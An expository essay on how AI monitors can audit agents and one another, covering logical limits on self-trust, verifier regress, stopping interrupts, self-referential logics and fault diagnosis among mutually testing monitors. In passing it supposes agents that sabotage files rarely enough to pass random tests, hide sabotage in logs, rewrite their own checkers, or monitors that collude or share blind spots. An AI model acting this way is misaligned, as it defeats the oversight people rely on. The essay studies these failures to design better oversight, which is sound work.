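The procrastination paradox concerns actions instead of reports. Suppose an endless series of monitors, one for each day, is responsible for pressing a button that shuts down a faulty agent. It doesn't matter which monitor presses it, or when, as long as one of them eventually does. Each monitor leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later monitor will press it, and otherwise presses it. Today's monitor reasons as follows:

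1. Tomorrow's monitor follows the same rule.
2. Tomorrow's monitor will therefore either press the button or have a proof that a later monitor will.
3. Whatever tomorrow's monitor proves is true.
4. So someone will press the button after today, and today's monitor can leave it alone.

Every monitor in the series can reason this way, so none ever presses the button. The mistake is in the third step, which grants each monitor the kind of trust in its equals that Löb's theorem rules out. If they all had that trust, each would prove the false statement that some monitor will press the button.

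A deadline solves the problem. If the series ends on day 30, the monitor on that day has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button. No company will run monitors forever, so the infinite version may not matter much, but a company can make a similar mistake on a small scale. If each shift may pass an unresolved alert to the next because the next shift is reliable, the alert can remain unresolved for as long as the company operates.

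Researchers have looked for designs that let agents trust their successors without falling into this trap. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a paper on open problems in such trust, two methods avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. One is model polymorphism, in which each self-update uses up one very large infinite number, and the other is the consistency waterfall. The paper doesn't present either as a complete solution, and one remaining concern is an agent's trust in other agents that reason as it does.

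Some of these designs rely on countdowns that never finish. Weaver adds to the proof system an endless list of symbols, κ₁, κ₂ and so on, with axioms stating that each is one greater than the next. No series of ordinary whole numbers can do this, because it would eventually fall below zero. But a proof can use only finitely many axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them, so adding the axioms to a consistent system can't produce a contradiction. In theory, this allows an endless chain of agents, though nobody could say what number the countdown starts from.

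### The top of a finite tower

Any hierarchy of monitors that a company can build is finite, so no other monitor audits the one at the top. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) describes this as a regress of verifiers. A proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checked it, the checker needs its own checker, and eventually there are no checkers left. Letting the last one verify itself doesn't help, because an error in it could cause it to report that it is correct.

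Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep raising the probability that a proof, a program or an AI system is free of errors, but can never reach certainty. This is true, but it applies equally to a pocket calculator, so it gives no special reason to distrust an AI monitor.

Yampolskiy also grants that probabilistic checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". That is too optimistic for a tower of related monitors. Suppose that every monitor misses the same 2 of every 100 errors, and that each independently catches 90% of the rest. One monitor would let through about 12 errors and three would let through just over 2, but even thirty would let through 2, so the company would need a different kind of check to do any better.

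Gumbau Mezquita turned the regress into a theorem in 2026. The tower has an AI system at the bottom, and each supervisor is supposed to certify that the system below it is safe. Every supervisor is a fully general program that can rewrite itself. The proof has three steps:

1. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a self-modifying supervisor will still do its job correctly after its next change. This follows from Rice's theorem.
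2. If the company adds another supervisor to settle the question, that supervisor is also self-modifying, so the same limit applies to it.
3. The top supervisor of a finite tower has nobody above it, so every certificate lower down depends on the uncertified top. In an endless tower, no level exists at which the question becomes decidable.

Gumbau Mezquita criticizes scalable oversight, a family of proposals for using AI to help supervise AI that may be more capable than its overseers. In one, two AI systems debate in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that all these proposals face a dilemma, because a supervisor weaker than the system it audits will have blind spots, while one strong enough to avoid them cannot be certified.

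### Whether a supervisor must match what it supervises

The dilemma rests on the premise that an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system below it, meaning that it can represent anything that system might compute. Gumbau Mezquita argues for this by considering a supervisor that observes the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. For any input outside that set, the system could change so that it misbehaves only on that input, and the supervisor would see no difference.

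This argument is sound for supervisors that only observe behaviour, but a proof checker works differently. For example, nobody can test a program that doubles whole numbers on every possible input, but a short proof shows that its output is always even, and a simple checker can confirm each step. The checker doesn't need to be able to run arbitrary programs or find the proof itself.

Checking a supplied proof is easier than deciding safety for all programs because the checker can reject any system that offers no valid proof, even one that is safe. The system being checked has the harder task of producing the proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this when discussing proof-carrying code, in which a program must come with a proof of its own safety. The verifier stays fast, but the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a fully general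 AI can supervise another.

The same approach can cover systems that rewrite themselves. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if every change a program makes to itself must carry a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes.

The theorem also applies only to supervisors that modify themselves. If the company freezes the top supervisor's code, there is no next change that could ruin it. Even for a self-modifying supervisor, the proof's third step is too strong, because Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about the particular supervisor the company uses. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that it is an empirical question whether a given system ever goes wrong in the way the theorems allow.

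Every certificate is conditional. Even a flawless proof depends on its axioms, the program that checked it, the hardware, and whether the statement it proves is the one the company cares about. This is a much weaker result than a general failure of supervision, since engineers in every field work with conditional guarantees.

The argument about blind spots also holds wherever nobody can supply a proof, which includes most of what M does when it reads transcripts. Gumbau Mezquita describes an extreme case where a company adds one new test every day. Each day, the system updates itself to pass all the tests so far and fail everything else, so it scores 100% every time but is never safe.

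The example works because the tests are predictable. If the company draws 100 tasks at random after the system is final, a system that fails on 5% of tasks has about a 0.6% chance of passing them all. But random testing is much less useful against rare failures. A system that fails on one task in 10,000 would pass all 100 tests about 99% of the time, and sabotage could be that rare.

A system that keeps working while its supervisor examines its latest change acts for a while without approval. The company can prevent this by pausing the system after every change, but the system will then get less done.

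### Where the tower could stop

People usually sit at the top and review whatever the monitors flag. A human reviewer doesn't share M's weights, and the company can hold the reviewer responsible. But Yampolskiy points out that the chain of verifiers typically ends with a single human, whose internal workings nobody can verify with current technology, and perhaps not even in principle. If several people reviewed the evidence independently, one person's mistakes would have less effect.

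Workload is a more immediate problem. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, describes a feedback loop in which reviewers with long queues start checking whether an AI's output looks right instead of whether it is right. As the output becomes more polished, they check less. Managers see the queue moving smoothly and raise the quotas. Sarma doesn't measure this loop, but cites earlier research showing that people monitor automated systems less actively as those systems become more reliable.

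Reviewers may also depend on the monitors below them for their evidence. In METR's investigation, the people could easily have missed any incident that the AI agents overlooked in the transcripts. A company can reduce this dependence by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that M did not flag.

Another option is to end the tower with a program small enough for people to inspect completely. Yampolskiy cites estimates of software errors that range from 2.3 to 50 per thousand lines. At those rates, a 400-line proof checker like the core of HOL Light would start with roughly one to twenty errors, which experts could reasonably hope to find, while a million-line program would have thousands. But the bugs in Lean's small kernel went unnoticed through years of use. A proof of correctness is not a complete safeguard either, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers about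 code that he had proved correct but not tried.

The systems below must also be unable to modify the program at the top. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that any self-modification must leave some part of the system unchanged, since otherwise there is no fixed standard for identifying what changed. A system that can also edit its own validators has no such fixed part. The paper is mainly about whether the system remains the same system, but the point also matters for audits. If A3 can rewrite the checker, people can't rely on the checker's approval, however carefully they inspected the original.

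A small checker can also verify only exact statements, so it can't judge whether A3 misled a colleague. A language model that could judge this would be far too large for anyone to inspect line by line.

Sarma proposes to stop the regress with an interrupt that is not itself a computed judgement. A monitor that has to reason about whether its own processing has gone wrong relies on the same processing that may be faulty, and adding another monitor to check the first only repeats the problem. Sarma concludes that the signal to stop must come from outside the reasoning. It should respond when a boundary is crossed, without weighing the expected benefits of stopping, and halt the process directly.

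Sarma compares this to pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which requires no deliberation. Sarma's interrupt also resembles a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its main program hangs, except that the interrupt would be an integral part of the agent. Sarma argues that a system whose every step maximises a score can't have such an interrupt, because stopping would just be another option with a score. Sarma considers it an open engineering question whether some other kind of artificial system could have one.

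The proposal is right that a stopping mechanism should not depend on the reasoning it is meant to stop. But a simple mechanism, such as a watchdog, isn't necessarily reliable. A watchdog gives no warning when it breaks, so someone still has to test it. A program that sabotages files while otherwise running normally may never trigger even a working watchdog.

Sarma's own criticism of safety filters raises a further difficulty for the interrupt. Sarma dismisses filters, arguing that no finite list of prohibitions can cover every situation and that a system governed by norms must recognise the principle behind a prohibition in situations nobody anticipated. It is hard to see how an interrupt could do this without some form of inference. In response to a demand for evidence, Sarma says that the mechanism follows logically from the need to block the regress. That would show at most that such a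 mechanism is necessary, not that anyone can build one.

Simple interrupts are still useful where the boundary is easy to detect. The company can cut off A3's access whenever A3 tries to delete a protected file, and nothing A3 writes to M will change that. The company has no comparable trigger for when M misjudges A3, because a device that could detect the mistake would have to judge A3 better than M does.

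## Logics in which a monitor can judge itself

If the company has nothing to put above M, it can let M judge itself and change M's rules of reasoning so that no contradiction follows. Logicians have found several ways to do this, each of which drops an assumption of ordinary reasoning, such as that every verdict is either right or wrong, or that whatever M may assert is true.

### Verdicts that stay undetermined

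Kripke gave up the assumption that every statement is true or false. In his construction, the word "true" at first applies to nothing, then comes to apply to more statements in stages. Each stage evaluates statements using only the values from earlier stages. "P or Q" becomes true as soon as one part is true, even if the other has no value yet, and becomes false only when both parts are false. "Not P" has no value until P has one.

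The same procedure works for the auditors that revoke each other's certificates. A certificate becomes invalid once one auditor that revokes it is valid, and valid once every auditor that revokes it is invalid. Take the ring of three again, where M revokes N, N revokes K and K revokes M, with the undisputed human investigator also revoking M:

| Stage | Investigator | M | N | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
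| 0 | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| 1 | valid | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| 2 | valid | invalid | undetermined | undetermined |
| 3 | valid | invalid | valid | undetermined |
| 4 | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |

At stage 2, M becomes invalid although K is still undetermined, because one valid revocation is enough. Stage 5 would be the same as stage 4, so stage 4 is a fixed point. No later stage reverses a value, since settling more certificates can only fill gaps. If a fleet has a finite number of verdicts, the process therefore ends after at most as many stages as there are verdicts.

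Without the investigator, every certificate in the ring depends on another one, so stage 1 is the same as stage 0 and all three stay undetermined. If M and N revoke only each other, they stay undetermined too.

The two cases still differ in their fixed points. The staged process gives the least fixed point, which settles as few statements as possible, but there may be others. When M and N revoke each other, the two outcomes that obey the company's rule are also fixed points. The ring of three has no such outcome, and the least fixed point is its only one. Kripke calls a statement paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. The lecture notes *The Central Theorems of Kripke’s Theory of Truth* show that the liar sentence is paradoxical, while a sentence that asserts its own truth can be true in one fixed point and false in another. M's verdict "M is sound" can also be true in one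 and false in another if all M's other verdicts are correct.

The company's software can print "undetermined" next to the three certificates, but M can't state that they are undetermined in the language that Kripke constructs. If "K is valid" has no truth value, then neither does "K is not valid". Adding "undetermined" to the language would break the construction, which relies on never withdrawing anything. M would record at stage 1 in the table that K is undetermined, and would have to withdraw that record at stage 4.

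Waiting until the process ends doesn't help either, because M could then write, "This verdict is wrong or undetermined." If the verdict is right, it is wrong or undetermined. If it is wrong or undetermined, it is right. Kripke concluded that people can describe the gaps only from a richer language, after reflecting on the process, and wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained. *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* (2010) makes the same objection, pointing out that in Kripke's scheme the sentence "The liar sentence is not grounded" has no truth value itself. (A grounded sentence is one that the staged process settles.)

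Kripke considers "closing off" the language by counting everything unsettled as not true. The company could likewise count all undetermined certificates as invalid. M could then report that K is not valid, but the company's rule would fail, because all three certificates in the ring would be invalid although no valid auditor had revoked any of them. The rule would still hold for certificates that the process had already settled.

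Another drawback is that harmless generalisations lose their truth values. If the ring is in the fleet, "Every valid certificate is valid" is undetermined. Kripke describes a variant that avoids this by counting a statement as true if it is true however one assigns truth values to the undetermined statements. But under that variant, "K is valid or K is not valid" is true even though neither half is true.

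This is easy to compute for a finite fleet. For the whole language of arithmetic, the stages continue past every finite number and stop only at the first nonrecursive ordinal. That sequence is too long for any program to lay out in order, so no program can complete the construction.

### Asserting less than truth

Weaver keeps self-reference but replaces "true" with "assertible", which means that a perfect rational justification exists. M may infer "P is assertible" from P, but not P from "P is assertible". Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle, "P or not P", for statements about assertibility, because two proofs might each depend on whether the other is valid.

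Let L be the verdict "L is not assertible". If M assumes L, it can infer that L is assertible, which contradicts L. M therefore concludes that L is false, and that "L is false" is assertible. The argument stops there because M cannot infer L from "L is assertible". If it could, the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible, but this is L itself, so L would be both true and false. If M could use excluded middle, it could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

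M can use this system to prove that all its own theorems are assertible:

1. A special axiom states that each of the system's main axioms is assertible.
2. The special axiom is assertible too, because M may pass from any statement to its assertibility.
3. If P and "if P, then Q" are both assertible, then Q is assertible.
4. Every proof starts from axioms and proceeds by steps like the third, so every line of every proof is assertible.

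This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because M has not proved that its theorems are true. To make the result useful, the company changes M's licence so that "P is assertible" permits whatever P permits. The new licence covers N's reports, as the licence for provable statements did, and also works in the two cases where that licence failed. If M knows that, for each day, there is a separate proof that A3 will keep to its rules that day, it can infer that "A3 keeps to its rules every day" is assertible. If M knows only that P is either true or provable, P is assertible in both cases.

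However, M's self-assessment provides very little information. Weaver notes that if the original proof system S is consistent, so is the enlarged system, because one can interpret "assertible" as applying to every statement. M can therefore never prove that any statement is not assertible, and "All my theorems are assertible" would hold even if "assertible" applied to everything.

The assurance comes from a theorem that Weaver proves from outside the enlarged system. If every axiom of S is true, the enlarged system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone isn't enough. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent system, but Weaver's extension of that system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every statement would be assertible, and the licence would let M approve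 any action. The company therefore still has to trust that the axioms of S are true.

### Believing without believing that one believes

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the rules for belief. Löb's theorem applies to an agent's beliefs if the agent can form sentences that refer to themselves and its beliefs follow the same rules as provability. One of those rules is that if the agent believes P, it also believes that it believes P.

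Standard logics of belief include these rules and add that an agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can form self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem then implies that it does believe a contradiction, just as a proof system that proved its own consistency would also prove a contradiction.

The 2024 logics let M believe that A3 is sound without believing that it believes this. They replace the old rule with a weaker requirement. In one logic, M may believe P only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows P, and in the other, only if its knowledge doesn't rule this out. Both logics block the proof of Löb's theorem and still let M believe that it believes no contradictions.

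However, both logics keep two rules that together produce a different paradox: whatever M knows is true, and M knows whatever the logic proves. Let H be the sentence "M does not know H". If M knew H, H would be true, so M would not know it. The logic therefore proves that M does not know H, which is H itself. But M knows whatever the logic proves, so M knows H. Kripke mentions that Richard Montague and David Kaplan had found paradoxes of this kind by the early 1960s. The logics avoid this paradox only if M cannot form H, but the 2024 paper rejects bans on self-reference as unsuitable for humanlike agents.

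### An arithmetic that includes its own consistency

An axiom can state that the proof system that contains it is consistent. But adding such an axiom to any ordinary system makes the system inconsistent, by Gödel's argument. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes arithmetics weak enough to remain consistent with such an axiom.

In the main example, M can prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two numbers have a product. It can still check whether a given number is the product of two others. M must also use a restricted proof method, semantic tableau, which proves a statement by assuming it is false and showing that every resulting case ends in a contradiction.

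Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. If M starts with 2 and doubles it ten times, the result has 12 binary digits. If M instead squares it ten times in succession, the result has 1,025. Gödel's argument needs a number whose digits encode a description of the number itself. Squaring lets a short description define a number with more than enough digits to encode that description, while addition alone produces too few.

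The method of proof matters for a similar reason. The tableau method can derive each case of "P or not P" as a theorem, and the system stays consistent. But if the company makes every such case an axiom, the system becomes inconsistent, even though the same change would add no new theorems to an ordinary system. With these axioms, M can combine a proof of P with a proof of "if P, then Q" into a proof of Q that is hardly longer than the two together, which makes proofs short enough for Gödel's argument to work again.

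These systems can still include, in a slightly different language, everything that Peano arithmetic proves of the form "every number passes this check". "This program never deletes the protected file" has that form, because one can check each step of the program's run. The method doesn't add claims such as "A3 eventually answers every request", which are true only if each request has some later step at which A3 answers it.

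The result is useless as a self-audit, because M proves its consistency by citing an axiom that states it, and an inconsistent system could do the same. The evidence for consistency is Willard's proof that the system is consistent if the axioms it builds on are true. Willard also describes work by Sergei Artemov, who keeps full Peano arithmetic but gives up proving consistency as a single statement. Peano arithmetic can instead prove an endless series of theorems, each stating that a larger part of its axioms does not lead to 0 = 1, and together the parts cover all the axioms.

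### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing truth with probability. In an extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that Kripke's approach leaves too many useful statements undefined, especially in discussions of self-reference. Giving a statement a probability of 0.7 or 0.2 conveys more information than calling it "undetermined".

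Let P(φ) be the probability that M gives to a statement φ. M's language also contains a symbol for P, so M can give probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

For example, if M gives "A3 is sound" a probability of 0.73, M is certain that this probability lies between 0.72 and 0.74. It is also certain of any narrower range around 0.73, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.73.

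*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* applies the principle to a probabilistic liar. Let G be the statement "M gives G a probability below 0.5", and let P(G) be the probability M gives it. If P(G) were above 0.5, M would give probability 1 to that fact, which makes G false, so P(G) would have to be 0. If P(G) were below 0.5, M would give probability 1 to that fact, which is G itself, so P(G) would have to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be 0.5. M then gives probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 0.5 to its being below 0.5. If M had to give probability 1 to the exact value, it would have to give G probability 0, which is again a contradiction.

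The same looseness is necessary when M is certain of a statement. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even a minimal theory of self-referring probability becomes inconsistent if being certain of φ always makes one certain of that certainty. When M is certain of φ, the reflection principle requires M to be certain that P(φ) is above 0.999, and likewise for any other number below 1, but not that P(φ) equals 1.

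M obeys the principle but cannot be certain that it does, since that general certainty would again lead to a contradiction. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist without showing how to compute them. The probabilities also don't have to be accurate. M could satisfy the principle perfectly while assigning 99% probability to the soundness of an agent that was deleting files.

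### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness to deal with programs like A4, which consults a judge and then does the opposite. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can call to answer questions that ordinary computation can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle.

Each question is whether a given program that outputs 0 or 1 has a probability above some threshold p of outputting 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer, including by choosing at random.

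Suppose A4 asks the oracle, "Will I keep the protected file with probability above 0.5?" A4 then deletes the file if the answer is yes and keeps it if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so A4 keeps the file with probability 1 − q. If q were below 0.5, A4 would keep the file with probability above 0.5, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, and q would be 1. If q were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer no, and q would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 0.5. If the threshold is 0.9 instead, the oracle answers yes 10% of the time and A4 keeps the file 90% of the time.

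A graph of this example shows why a consistent value has to exist. The horizontal axis is q, and the vertical axis is the chance of a yes that the rules require for that q. The graph is at 1 when q is below 0.5 and at 0 when q is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the rules allow every value from 0 to 1, so a vertical line joins the two parts. The oracle is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, because the required chance equals q there. The vertical line crosses the diagonal at 0.5. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at that point, the graph would jump across the diagonal without touching it.

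Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to many questions at once. It guarantees that at least one set of answer probabilities is an acceptable response to itself if three conditions hold. The possible sets must form a closed, bounded region without dents, the acceptable responses to each set must form a similar region that is never empty, and the graph of these responses must include its boundary. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version that covers every program and every threshold together. The proof that self-referring probabilities exist also uses Kakutani's theorem.

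Such an oracle would give the company the right probabilities for A4's actions but wouldn't reveal what A4 will do in a particular case. Fallenstein and colleagues treat each call to the oracle as a separate random event, even when two calls contain the same question, so the company may get a yes about A4 when A4 got a no.

Self-confirming questions are another weak point. Suppose A1 asks whether it will keep the file with a probability above 0.5, and keeps it only if the answer is yes. An oracle is correct whether it always answers yes, always answers no, or tosses a fair coin. The theorem guarantees that an oracle exists, but there are many, and the rules don't determine which one to use.

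The oracle also lets two agents predict each other without an endless loop. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that if each agent uses the oracle to choose its best action, the two reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. For example, suppose A4 hides sabotage in one of two logs and M has time to read only one. At equilibrium, each picks a log by a fair coin toss, even if it knows all of the other's code, and M catches A4 half the time.

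A program can compute the oracle's answer probabilities for a finite list of questions if the programs in those questions call the oracle a limited number of times and ask only questions on the list. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the list into a game whose equilibria give the probabilities. For the general case, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes versions of the oracle that are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that each eventually settles. The company has no general method for knowing when an answer has settled.

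### Trusting one's later judgement

A company that runs M for years also needs to know whether M can rely today on what it will conclude later. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that can rely on its own later conclusions, using probabilities instead of proofs. The program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as claims about what A3's code outputs on a particular input, and revises them every day as it finds more proofs.

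The program works like a market in which each statement has shares that pay $1 if the statement is true, and the share price is the program's probability for that statement. The program sets its prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could profit from any pattern of errors it detected in the prices, so the program has to correct such patterns over time.

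This also applies to patterns in the program's beliefs about itself. The program learns to judge a series of statements of the form "φ will have a probability above 0.7 on day n" accurately, but only to within a margin that shrinks over time.

Its version of the liar sentence is "The price of this statement on day n will be below 80 cents." Traders would buy if they thought this more than 80% likely, pushing the price up, and sell if they thought it less likely. The price therefore gets closer and closer to 80 cents, and traders can't reliably predict which side of 80 cents it will be on.

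The self-trust property concerns what the program would believe today if it learned what it will believe later. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

So if M worked this way and learned that it would later be more than 90% confident that A3's code never deletes the file, it would be at least about 90% confident now, without needing to see the later reasoning. Löb's theorem prevents a monitor that needs proofs from relying on a successor in this way.

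The word "about" is essential. If M learned that tomorrow's price for the liar statement would be 80 cents or more, it would know that the statement was false, so it should not defer to its later self's 80% confidence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust result avoids this problem by giving the program only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. A soft threshold replaces the sharp one, so M never learns exactly which side of 80 cents the price falls on.

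The program is computable but far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run. The theorem doesn't specify when M's self-trust becomes reasonable, and until then M could be badly wrong about A3.

Christiano and other researchers have since proposed heuristic estimators, hypothetical algorithms that estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. They suggest that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If M estimates that A3's code fails on 40 test inputs but can predict that this is probably 5 too low, it should have answered 45. Such an estimator could trust its own estimates in the sense that its best guess about their error would always be zero. It is still a conjecture that an algorithm can do this for all the problems the researchers have in mind.

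The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What M can say about itself | What M cannot say | Can a computer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke's fixed points | Which of its verdicts are true, where the stages settle them | That a verdict is undetermined | Yes for a finite fleet, no for all of arithmetic |
| Weaver's assertibility | That everything it proves is assertible | That everything it proves is true, or that any statement is not assertible | A program can check the proofs |
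| Löb-safe logics | That it believes no contradictions | That it always believes that it holds its beliefs, or "M does not know this sentence" | A program can check the proofs |
| Willard's arithmetics | That it is consistent | That any two numbers have a product | A program can check the proofs |
| Probabilistic reflection | That its probability for a statement lies within any open interval that contains it | The exact probability in every case, or that it always obeys the reflection principle | The existence proof gives no method |
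| Reflective oracles | Whether its chance of an output is above or below a threshold | A reliable yes or no when the chance equals the threshold | Yes for suitable finite lists of questions, only in the limit for the general case |
| Logical inductors | That its later probabilities deserve trust, approximately and in the long run | That they deserve trust by a given date or at a sharp threshold | Yes, but too slowly to use |
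| Heuristic estimators | That it expects no error in a particular direction (conjectured) | That its estimate is exactly right | Unknown |

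## Groups of monitors that test one another

The company can run several monitors that check each other, rather than change how M reasons about itself. Any monitor may be flawed, so a single verdict is weak evidence, but the company can sometimes tell which monitors to believe by considering all the verdicts together.

Computer engineers worked on this problem in the 1960s. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) expected future computers to consist of chips that could test one another, and asked when such tests would be enough to locate the faulty ones. Their report, published as a journal article in 1967, started a field called system-level diagnosis. Researchers still use its model; *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies it to processors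 connected in grids.

The model describes units as working or faulty. Each unit tests some of the others and reports whether they work, under two rules:

- A working unit always reports correctly.
- A faulty unit may report anything about any unit it tests.

Engineers call the full set of test results the syndrome. A set of units fits the syndrome if the syndrome could arise when exactly those units are faulty. A system can identify up to t faulty units if, whenever no more than t are faulty, only one set of t or fewer units fits the syndrome.

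The second rule assumes nothing about how units fail, so it covers a monitor that lies to protect another, even though the engineers had broken circuits in mind.

### Two monitors that accuse each other

Suppose M and N test each other, each reports that the other is faulty, and the company knows that at most one of them is. The faulty monitor's report is false and the other's is correct, but the company cannot tell from the reports which monitor is faulty, because they are consistent with either case.

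A group of 2t monitors cannot always identify t faulty members by testing one another. Suppose the group splits into two halves, and every monitor passes the members of its own half and fails those of the other. Either half could be the faulty one. Identifying up to t faulty monitors therefore takes a group of at least 2t + 1.

Each unit also needs at least t testers. If M has fewer, M and all its testers could be faulty without the total exceeding t, and the company would then have no reliable report about M.

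Both conditions are necessary, but whether they are sufficient depends on who tests whom. Preparata and colleagues proved that with 2t + 1 or more units, some arrangement of tests can always identify up to t faulty ones. One such arrangement is for every unit to test every other. At least t + 1 units are then working, and they form a loop in which each unit passes the next. The company can trust any loop of that size, because if one member were faulty, the unit that passed it would be faulty too, and so on around the loop, which would make more than t faulty units. The trusted units' test results then show which of the others are faulty.

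Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that the two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other. Without that restriction, the arrangement has to meet further conditions. Three monitors, at most one of them faulty, show why:

| Tests | Can the company always find the faulty monitor? |
|---|---|
| M tests N, N tests K, K tests M | Yes |
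| M tests N, N tests M, M tests K | No |

Both arrangements have three monitors, each tested by one other, so both meet the two conditions. In the lower one, M and N can each report the other as faulty while M reports K as sound. K tests nobody, so it can't help determine whether M or N is right.

### Five monitors, two of them faulty

Now suppose the company has five monitors, arranged in a circle, and knows that at most two are faulty. Each monitor tests the next two. No two monitors test each other and each has two testers, so the company can always identify the faulty ones.

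Suppose monitors 1 and 2 are faulty and give misleading reports:

| Tester | Report on the next monitor | Report on the one after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 is working | 3 is faulty |
| 2 | 3 is faulty | 4 is faulty |
| 3 | 4 is working | 5 is working |
| 4 | 5 is working | 1 is faulty |
| 5 | 1 is faulty | 2 is faulty |

Taking a vote would give the wrong answer. Both of monitor 3's testers call it faulty although it works, while monitor 2, which is faulty, has one accuser and one supporter. The company can instead reason as follows:

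1. If 5 were faulty, 3 and 4 would be faulty too, because both report that 5 is working. That would make three faulty monitors, so 5 must be working.
2. Monitor 5's reports are therefore correct, and 1 and 2 are faulty.
3. At most two monitors are faulty, so 3 and 4 are working.

This takes ten tests. The company could halve the number by having each monitor test only the next one, which leaves only the results in the middle column of the table. It could still tell that 5 works, since otherwise 4 and 3 would be faulty as well, and so that 1 is faulty. But 2 reports 3 as faulty, and the only report on 2 comes from 1, so the company can't tell whether 2 or 3 is the other faulty monitor. It would have to replace 1 with a working monitor and test again. Preparata and colleagues call this sequential diagnosis, because each round has to identify only one faulty unit.

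### Why a monitor's test of itself adds nothing

Let F and G be two different sets of monitors, either of which might be the set of faulty monitors. A general theorem states that no pattern of test results fits both sets if and only if some monitor outside both tests a monitor that is in exactly one of them. *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (Liu, Hu and Gao, 2018) credits the theorem's main form to work by Dahbura and Masson.

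Such a test separates F from G because the tester works whichever set is faulty. It therefore correctly reports "faulty" in one case and "working" in the other.

If there is no such test, some pattern fits both sets. To see this, consider any single test:

- If the tester is in F, it may report anything when F is the faulty set, including whatever it would report if G were. The same holds with F and G exchanged.
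- If the tester is outside both sets, the monitor it tests is either in both or in neither, so the correct report is the same in both cases.

Every report can therefore be the same whether F or G is faulty.

If M tests itself, the test cannot separate F from G, because M would have to be outside both sets as the tester and inside one of them as the monitor under test. The company can therefore delete every self-test and still tell apart every pair of sets it could tell apart before.

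A self-test can still happen to reveal a fault. If M reports that it is faulty, then it is, because a working monitor would have correctly reported that it was working. But a faulty M may also report that it is working, so the company can't rely on a self-test to reveal the fault.

### When every monitor might be faulty

The theorem also shows that mutual testing can never rule out the possibility that every monitor is faulty. If F is the set of all the monitors, no monitor is outside F, so no test can separate F from any other set. *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (Zhu, 2017) points out that "all units are faulty" fits every pattern of results, and that this is why people assume an upper limit on the number of faults. The company therefore needs a reason other than the test results to believe in the limit t.

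A shared failure can easily push the number of faulty monitors over the limit. Suppose each of five monitors has a 10% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that more than two are faulty is about 0.9%. If all five run M's weights and the fault is in the weights, either all are faulty or none are, so the chance is 10%. With eleven monitors, the chance that more than five are faulty falls to about 0.03% if the faults are independent, but stays at 10% if all eleven are copies of M.

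Copies of M that share a blind spot may also pass one another, which produces the same test results as a group of working monitors. If each monitor in a loop passes the next, either none of them is faulty or all of them are.

Mixing model families helps if no family supplies too many of the monitors. A flaw shared by a whole family counts as one fault for each member, so a group that tolerates t faults can include at most t monitors from any one family. A group of five tolerates two faults, so it can include at most two monitors from M's family. A flaw shared by those two would reach that limit, and an unrelated fault in a third monitor would exceed it. The company has to measure how often related models fail together.

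Comparing answers doesn't avoid the problem. *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, by Thulasiraman and Su, describes a variant in which two units receive the same task and their outputs are compared. The variant assumes that a working unit and a faulty one always disagree, but it allows two faulty units to agree. Two copies of M that give the same answer could therefore both be right or both be making M's usual mistake.

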